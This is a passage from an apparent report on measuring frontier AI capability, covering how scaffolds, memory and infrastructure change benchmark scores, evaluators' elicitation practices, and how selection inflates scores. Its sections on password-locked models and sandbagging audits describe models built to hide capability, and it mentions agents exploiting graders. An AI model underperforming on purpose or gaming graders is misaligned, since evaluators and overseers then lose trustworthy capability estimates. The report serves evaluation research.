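Zhang and colleagues compared three harnesses on software repair, and their results give a rough idea of which steps matter. The middle version compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full version also made the model check its own work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Kimi K2.6 gained 7 points from the first set of changes and 1.5 from the second, while GLM-5.1 gained 4 and 9. The smaller gains could be noise, but the two models seem to have lost points at different steps.

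### Loops, panels and plans

Most of METR's time-horizon measurements use one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The model can use the latest result in every decision, but nothing in the loop makes it reconsider its approach. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model advises on strategy, several copies propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

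Some scaffolds use a planner followed by an executor. In Starace's version, the model writes a plan without any tools, and a fresh copy of the same model then carries it out. The plan can keep a long run on course, but the planner writes it before seeing any files or web pages, so a wrong guess can mislead the executor. METR saw a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

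Starace also tested a planner-actor-rater scaffold, loosely modelled on Triframe. Its rater reviews an answer the actor has already produced, while Triframe's raters compare possible actions before any is taken. Results for one design therefore may not apply to the other.

### The GAIA study

Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, then tested five models with ReAct and the other two scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts at every question. The table gives the percentage of Level 2 attempts that were correct, excluding runs affected by a particular software fault.

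| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

No scaffold was best for every model. The planner-executor gave Gemini its highest score and Haiku its lowest. Opus scored 21 points below GPT-5.5 when both used ReAct, but 6 points above it when both used the planner-actor-rater.

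Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This was true at Level 1 within the Claude family, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It was not true at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all.

That failure depends heavily on the results for ReAct, which had different tools. Its agent had to operate a web browser page by page, while the other two scaffolds shared a web-search tool and a text editor. The Level 2 gap between those two scaffolds was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and about 1 for Opus, the pattern Starace had predicted. But Gemini doesn't fit that pattern, because it had a gap of 11 points despite being one of the strongest models. The study therefore gives no simple rule linking capability to sensitivity.

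The software fault occurred when agents fetched web pages and Anthropic's service returned an error code that its client software couldn't handle. It spoiled 314 runs, all of them Claude runs in the two structured scaffolds. If these runs count as failures, the Opus gap falls to 14 points. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others, which may be wrong if the questions that required fetching pages were harder. In all, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete.

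Starace also switched reasoning off for every model because its cost was unpredictable in pilot runs. A written plan may help less when a model already plans in its private reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

Starace also predicted that the planner-executor would help most on questions with attached documents. This prediction failed more clearly, since only one of ten comparisons supported it, and that one no longer did when the faulty runs were excluded.

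The scaffolds also differed in how many tool calls agents made and how often they succeeded despite a failed call. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, the planner-actor-rater about 9 and the planner-executor about 6. When a tool call failed, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with the planner-actor-rater and 51% with the planner-executor. A rater or a written plan may help an agent recover, but Starace didn't test this. Operating a browser page by page also takes more calls in any case.

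### Comparisons that found little difference

Developers put a great deal of work into their own coding agents, so METR's general-purpose scaffolds might understate what models can do. METR tested this in February 2026 with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better editing tool. Claude Code is also mainly a loop, but it can start extra copies of the model to search or plan. Both have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds.

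METR compared the scaffolds' time horizons on many random resamples of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe looked better if anything, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages don't establish how large a difference the data can rule out.

Opus 4.5 was still improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, so the limit could have held Claude Code back. When METR raised it to 32 million, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

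The developers' scaffolds might still do better than they did in this test. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 specialised for coding, might work much better in Codex, but doubts that its time horizon would be more than twice as long. Both products are also designed for a human user, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work, although there was no user to reply.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success but a very large difference in reported cost. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

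| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Goose and OpenCode differ by 8 points with MiniMax (95% confidence interval 0 to 18 points). The experiment was too small to show that the scaffolds perform equally well. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly lower counts of solved tasks for some combinations, which would widen the largest gap to 10 points.

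OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but part of that gap probably comes from differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per run with Qwen, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, which is very little given that a model normally processes its instructions and history again on every turn. Vats and Golev list token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. If the counts are comparable, a shared token budget would constrain OpenCode long before Goose.

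The scaffolds also failed in different ways, with a similar pattern for both models. Goose most often stopped without a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. OpenCode was more likely than OpenHands-SDK to run out of time with MiniMax, and it never submitted a solution that failed only at verification. Scaffolds with similar pass rates can therefore fail for different reasons, and raising the time limit would not help them all equally.

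### Large gaps in software repair

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, prefers to test all models in one scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives them only a command line. To check that setup, CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also reports results for three OpenAI models in Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gap | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 57.7 |
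| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 | 52.4 |

GPT-5.4 leads its nano version by 13 points in Terminus-2 and by less than 3 in Codex. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so noise cannot explain a change that large. Most of the apparent difference in capability between the two models came from how well they could use a bare command line.

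Claude models didn't show the same handicap. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2 (Anthropic reported 53.4%), and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% (Anthropic reported 51.6%). A uniform scaffold that suits Claude models and disadvantages smaller GPT models will favour Anthropic in any average that includes the benchmark. The scaffold doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because even in Codex, CAIS's results for GPT-5.4 and the mini version were 3 to 4 points lower than OpenAI's.

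Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. The CAIS results fit that view, since the gap was smallest for the strongest of the three GPT-5.4 models.

The largest gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents that Kapoor and colleagues built partly because evaluators rarely compared scaffolds. They found that earlier work had run four or more of their models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine chosen benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues quote the leaderboard's results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified for two scaffolds, one specialised for software repair and one generalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold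 and 34% in the generalist one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

These figures show how well each combination of model and scaffold did, but they don't explain the differences. The leaderboard's data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations are missing, so analysts can only partly separate the effects of models and scaffolds.

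Liu's audit traced a gap between two scaffolds on the leaderboard to ungraded runs. On the airline customer-service tasks, the generalist scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points across nine models. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a recognised way, and the generalist often ended it differently. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of the generalist's runs, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and the leaderboard recorded ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, the generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed.

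Much of that rise comes from tasks where the agent only had to look something up. The benchmark counts such a task as passed if the database is unchanged, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change to the database, the generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%. The same rule applies to both scaffolds, so the comparison is fair, but the corrected score isn't strong evidence of skill. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and now label the generalist's published airline scores as lower bounds.

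Liu's regrading shows that a missing grade can look exactly like an elicitation gap. It doesn't explain the 34-point gaps in software repair, where the grader works differently.

### What the agent remembers

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent must discover the rules and then use them, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

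| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows long. The best score is 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. If this benchmark were one of ten in an equally weighted average, the choice of harness would change the average by 3.7 points.

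The better memory also made the runs cheaper, so a larger token budget would be an expensive substitute for it. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% result cost about $26,000. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

An earlier OpenAI experiment supports this explanation. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and switching to compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a high score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in the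 same direction with Astra.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

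### Memory, processors and connections

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

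Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would not have solved the task anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of standard software packages and, under a tight memory limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

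The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. A fixed memory limit blocks the same approaches every time, so the lost points are part of the elicitation gap, although Anthropic calls them infrastructure noise. Points lost to time limits are also part of the gap. Buchanan and colleagues found that these limits could make slower agents look less capable.

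The connection to the model can affect scores even more. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through the company's own programming interface than through the standard one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. When Epoch AI tested hosting companies, some cut answers short or rejected requests because of rate limits. Counting these service failures as wrong answers understates the model's capability.

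### Why the results differ

GPT-5 appears in two of these comparisons, with very different results. CAIS found a gap of 25% between Codex and Terminus-2, while METR found no advantage for Codex over Triframe. The tasks differed, but so did the scaffolds compared with Codex. Perhaps Triframe suits GPT-5 about as well as Codex does, and Terminus-2 suits it badly. Even if two well-made scaffolds produce similar scores, a poor one could still lower them.

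The fit between model and scaffold could explain much of the variation. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR used those scaffolds as baselines, so it compared Claude Code and Codex with the default scaffold that seemed to suit each model better. Starace's statistical test confirms that scaffold effects vary by model. But none of these studies isolated the reason for a good fit, such as training with a particular editing tool. The CAIS comparison, for example, changed the tools, instructions and loop at once.

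Memory has more direct support, because OpenAI and ARC Prize changed how the harness handled context while keeping the model and the games the same. Both changed how it handled private reasoning and long histories at the same time, so their figures do not show how much each change contributed. They also did not test whether the gap grows with the length of the run. If it does, that could explain why Vats and Golev found only small differences in runs of at most 15 minutes, where an agent has less time to forget anything important.

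The type of task clearly matters in some cases. The gap between scaffolds for Opus on GAIA grew from 3 points at Level 1 to 28 at Level 2, and memory limits mattered more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench. Other apparent differences between tasks may be chance. Vats and Golev found that OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of tasks that required writing a program from scratch and the other two scaffolds each solved 38%, but each scaffold had only 16 attempts.

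Token budgets are less likely to explain METR's null result, at least for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, because METR tested that combination with a larger budget. Noise could still explain the results of the small studies, and evaluators need repeated runs to distinguish it from a scaffold effect.

Faults in the test explain part of the variation, and several of them affected one scaffold more than another. The missing grades lowered the generalist agent's scores on the airline tasks, and the structured scaffolds scored lower on GAIA because of the web-fetching error. METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers from the developers' scaffolds because the answers contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the problem by reading the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the default scaffold, and it rescored the answers before comparing time horizons.

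## How evaluators elicit capability and decide when to stop

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines also center on reading the transcripts of failed runs, the practice that exposed the scoring fault. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate the score a model could reach with moderate further work, without having to do all of that work first.

### From basic elicitation to the test set

Evaluators first fine-tune the model, at least until it follows instructions, uses tools and behaves sensibly as an agent. They put it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model must reason step by step, run commands, read the output and handle tasks too long for its context. It should not be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models. If evaluators have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

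Evaluators then run the agent on a *development set*, tasks used only to improve the setup. They read the failures, look for the most important causes, fix what they can and run the agent again. Once they stop changing the setup, they run the agent on a separate *test set* and report that score. Using separate tasks guards against a setup that works only on the development set.

### Three kinds of failure

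METR sorts failures by how easily further elicitation would remove them.

A *spurious* failure has little to do with capability, and its fix works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold may accidentally cut off part of the instructions, or the agent may submit unchecked work with most of its tokens unused. Ethical refusals are also spurious, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Evaluators correct every spurious failure, including those they first see on the test set. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, correct the run partway through and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

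A *real* failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use something it read earlier. Evaluators try to remove such failures on the development set, but any that occur on the test set lower the score. A real failure does not prove that the model has reached the limit of its capability, because METR also counts failures as real if preventing them would require a better tool that takes a lot of work to build.

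A *trade-off* is a failure with an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less could produce mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators may correct trade-offs at test time, as they would spurious failures, or work on them before testing and accept any that remain.

How evaluators treat failures can change the score considerably. In an invented example, an agent solves 42 of 100 test tasks. Of its 58 failures, 12 are spurious, 18 are trade-offs and 28 are real. The team has already worked on the trade-offs using the development set. If it repairs the faults behind the spurious failures and reruns those 12 tasks, the agent solves 8 of them, which raises its score from 42% to 50%.

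| Spurious failures | Trade-offs stay as failures | Trade-offs count as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and rerun | 50 | 68 |
| Count as successes | 54 | 72 |

The guidelines permit all four scores. Counting a run as a success is the most generous option, since the agent might have failed later for some other reason. Counting trade-offs as successes, like taking the best setup for each family, is more suitable for a specialist who adapts the agent to each job than for a product with a single configuration.

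METR offers some tests for deciding whether a borderline failure is spurious or real. A bad habit is spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious problem, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use has a real one. A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if one passage added to every prompt would supply that knowledge, as with today's date, and real if each task needs its own hint.

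### Stopping after five causes

Evaluators can stop working on the development set once they have addressed all the spurious failures and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, evaluators can stop after addressing the five most important causes. An outside reviewer can check compliance by reading the failed test runs and confirming that each failure is of a permitted kind.

This makes the rule fairly easy to audit, but it limits only the number of causes evaluators must address. Fixing the same number in each task family can still leave more points unrecovered in one family than in another, just as equal spending can. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks in both software repair and hacking (again invented). In software repair, the five main causes account for 50 of the failures. In hacking, there are 20 causes with three failures each, so any five account for only 15.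 If the team removes five causes in each family and the agent then solves all the affected tasks, software repair rises from 40 to 90 and hacking from 40 to 55. Some of the remaining hacking failures may be beyond the model, but others may have causes the team could have removed if it had continued past five.

Evaluators finish by describing why the agent failed on each test run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to prove that no easy way exists, and METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and evaluators would compare their projections with what agents went on to achieve.

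Some results should make evaluators suspicious before they sign off on them. A low success rate on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation was poor. Correcting spurious failures should raise the score, so if excluding or rerunning faulty runs lowers it substantially, somebody may be gaming the evaluation.

METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

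### What METR and AISI do now

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, describes a shorter version of this procedure. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. They use a small development set to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and to adjust for spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any of its score came from exploiting the grader.

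The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take only about a day, but faults in the infrastructure or the tasks often force restarts. METR has kept the separate development set and the category of spurious failures, but its description includes neither the five-cause rule nor a fine-tuning step. Staff therefore seem to decide mostly by judgement how long to work on a particular model.

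AISI's researchers follow a checklist that includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and deciding in advance what type of analysis they will do. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. The checklist also covers fixing egregious failures, choosing tools and trying every prompt technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms. Trying every prompt technique is hard to use as a stopping rule because people can always write another prompt.

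An evaluator can also fix the method in advance and accept whatever score it produces. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI chose simple techniques so that others could reproduce them, and they present the results as a lower bound on what such techniques can elicit. They end a run when the agent has used all its tokens or when a separate language model judges that three submissions in a row are equivalent. If the agent is receiving feedback, they also end the run at the first fully correct answer. Anyone can apply these rules consistently, but they do not show whether a different scaffold would have done better.

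### Where the effort goes

OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received around two to three engineer-weeks of development, according to the appendix to METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). All the other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes.

We can't infer from the difference in engineer time how many points each model gained or missed. Ten of the twelve models in the paper's list of scaffolds, including the original Sonnet, ran in the same basic scaffold. The weeks spent on Sonnet presumably improved that scaffold, so the other nine models may have benefited too, but only where they shared Sonnet's weaknesses. METR ran o1 in a different scaffold, Triframe, because o1 had trouble using tools and responding to feedback.

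Even with the extra weeks, METR may have missed some easy gains for o1. It examined 32 of o1's failed runs and found that in 16 of them the agent had abandoned the task early, submitting either nonsense or unchecked work. If the agents still had plenty of tokens, much of this behaviour would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. An older version of GPT-4 gave up early in 8 of 31 failed runs, but this doesn't show that o1 was more prone to giving up, because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

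The evaluators could also have spent more on each attempt, since over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would cost for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes its results as a reasonable lower bound and acknowledges that proper elicitation can make a very large difference.

Effort also varies by task family. In the AISI study, models could use a command line and Python for coding and mathematics, but had no tools for HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam. Some settings were the same for every family but probably did not suit them all equally. Each call to a model allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The best amount for mathematics or software repair could differ. The scaffold also summarised the history once it reached 130,000 tokens, a limit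 chosen to suit the model with the smallest context window, so models with larger windows had to work from a summary sooner than necessary.

Academic researchers may have less access or time than specialist evaluators. *Frontier Lag* calls the resulting shortfall in published findings the "publication elicitation gap", and notes that publication delays and reporting practices may also affect it. The shortfall carries over into any aggregate that uses academic results.

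### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning can change how a model tends to respond, so it is useful when evaluators cannot find a good prompt. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model on examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to high scores. Reinforcement learning does not require example answers, but it does require a way to score attempts and a model that sometimes succeeds on its own.

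Either method can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it can already do. To separate the two, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model already has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out without supplying the capability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but may not include a French–English dictionary. The distinction matters less for someone who holds the weights, because they can also teach the model skills that take little training.

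To test an elicitation method, researchers need to know how much performance there is to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built *password-locked models*. They trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The strong model's score with the password was the known ceiling. They then tried to restore that score without the password on programming problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code.

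| Method | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on high-quality answers | Nearly all, except in explaining faults, where a large gap remained |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model | Some, but often far short of the ceiling |
| Supervised fine-tuning on high-quality answers from one subject area | Usually as much as with answers from all areas |
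| Reinforcement learning from an adequate starting level | Most, in programming and explaining faults |
| Reinforcement learning from a model producing random text | None |

On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution.

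Adding more examples did not make up for their poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B as examples, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below its own ceiling. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous capabilities. There is also no obvious source of better examples once a model surpasses the people who would write them.

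Reinforcement learning does not need such examples. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, Greenblatt and colleagues trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. The results depended on how well the locked model performed at the start. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at the subject, so it produced few correct answers to learn from and recovered less of its ability.

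These results do not establish that fine-tuning would work as well on an ordinary model. A password lock is a simple rule, but a model may fail to show a skill for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the strong model on each specific task before locking it, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. The locked model learned its weak answers from a model that had been trained to imitate the strong one, so reinforcement learning had a useful starting point, whereas an ordinary model might never attempt the right approach.

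They tested one objection, that fine-tuning had hidden the skills only superficially. In a toy problem, they trained small models from scratch to respond to a password. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still not many. This makes the main result more convincing, though it doesn't address the other differences.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern. Training on one correct example restored full performance in models built to underperform, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too. A gain after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding capability. It may still be good evidence that the earlier score was too low, which is what someone estimating capability needs to know.

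Fine-tuning can make elicitation uneven. It is easier in mathematics, where evaluators can get many checked answers, than in a field where experts must write and grade every example. An evaluator without the weights may have to use whatever training service the developer offers. If evaluators fine-tune for some families and only prompt for others, part of the difference between the scores will come from the method.

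### What elicitation was worth in 2023 and 2024

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much modest further work could add to an agent's score. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 families and gave agents 500,000 tokens for each task. With the same basic scaffold, the success rate rose from 5% for the raw version of GPT-4 to 30% for OpenAI's June 2023 release, a gain of 26 points when calculated from unrounded rates. METR's best agent gained about as much when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

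METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step, the agent generated eight candidate actions and took the one the reward model rated highest. The success rate rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a 95% interval of plus or minus 6 points, so the true gain could have been negligible or fairly substantial.

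The 26-point gain probably overstates the effect of OpenAI's training. METR spent only a day or two improving prompts for the raw model, and it chose some task families because a later GPT-4 agent could solve at least part of them. In the other direction, METR could use only OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, and its tasks did not focus on dangerous capabilities, where developers might have left more room for improvement. METR developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 and then transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledges may have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

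An earlier estimate expressed the value of elicitation in terms of training computation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the *compute-equivalent gain* as

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

where $C$ is the computation used to train the model, and $C'$ is the amount that would have been needed to reach the improved score without the enhancement. A small model called Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

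Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. AISI's figure of five to twenty probably comes from this survey, but most of the original numbers are lower bounds, and 20 is not their upper limit. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in individual estimates.

The estimates also vary widely by task. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the computation would have, but it didn't improve scores on many other language benchmarks. On many benchmarks, step-by-step prompting helped as much as using more than 9 times the computation. A single multiplier for elicitation is therefore a poor guide to how much an average score would rise, since that depends on which benchmarks are included.

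Later evidence doesn't support applying these numbers to current models. Developers now build some of the surveyed enhancements into their products. A model that already reasons step by step gains less from being told to do so, as the results for o3 Mini suggested. But newer models can gain more from a larger token budget. The performance of METR's 2024 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, whereas all ten models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million.

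The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage in two developers' scaffolds, which fits METR's 2024 finding that further work on a competently trained model adds little. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that, in general, a few basic components raise success quickly and further work on the scaffold then mainly improves safety and convenience, but it does not measure this pattern. One piece of supporting evidence is a deliberately minimal scaffold's reported score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

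Such a pattern could mislead an evaluator. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a harness with better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. An evaluator who had tried many refinements without changing the memory might have seen the score level off and wrongly concluded that little remained to gain. The number of refinements is a poor guide to the remaining gap if they all leave out the same essential component.

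### Should evaluators match an adversary?

Evaluators have the strongest reason to match an adversary's effort when a score will decide whether a model needs safeguards. Attackers will not limit themselves to the evaluator's setup, and improving a model is often inexpensive. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning to improve a model typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. METR adds that active elicitation by an outside evaluator makes it harder for a developer to pass by adjusting a model to fail the specific tasks in the test.

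However, an attacker can concentrate on one capability, while an evaluator has to examine many. Suppose it takes ten engineer-weeks (an invented figure) to match a serious attacker in one task family. Covering ten families for six models a year would take 600 engineer-weeks, or about 12 people working full time. Evaluators already struggle to keep up with less demanding work. METR says it has limited capacity, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

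Overestimating capability can also do harm by leading to needless restrictions, which can delay a useful product or take staff away from a more serious risk. If evaluators count every repairable failure as a success, they may credit the model with an ability that nobody could get from it in practice.

An alternative that takes less work is to do moderate elicitation and add a safety margin, treating the model as dangerous if its score comes within a set distance of the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends such margins because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. But to set the margin, evaluators have to estimate how much further elicitation would raise the score. METR ran its 2024 experiment partly to help with that choice. A margin based on the 8 points it gained would have been far too small for the 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3, though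 that difference came from different tasks and a much newer model.

Matching the adversary is easier to justify if evaluators do it only in the families where a high score would trigger safeguards. With two such families, the invented workload falls from 600 engineer-weeks to 120. Those families would then receive far more effort than the rest, so their fully elicited scores should not go into an average used to compare models. Evaluators can also run them under the common setup and use those scores in the average. The extra runs take little effort compared with the engineering, and the difference between the two scores directly measures how much the common setup missed.

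## Ways a measured score can exceed what the model can do

A published score can be too high, either because someone picked it for being high or because the agent earned points without using the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. Evaluators often call a measured score a lower bound, reasoning that a model cannot score points for something it is unable to do. The expected score is a lower bound under a valid setup within the budget, but a particular published score may not be.

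Write $h(m,f)$ for the points that come from leaked answers, exploits and similar faults. The earlier decomposition becomes

$$S(m,f)=P^*(m,f)-g(m,f)+h(m,f)+\varepsilon(m,f)$$

The score is too high on average when $h$ plus the average noise exceeds the gap. The noise averages to zero if the evaluators fix the setup in advance, but not if they choose one because it scored well.

### Picking the highest of several scores

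Suppose a model would score 50 on average under any of $k$ setups, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The highest score then exceeds 50 by $c_k s$ on average, where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Setups tried ($k$) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_k$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
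| Excess if $s=3$ points | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

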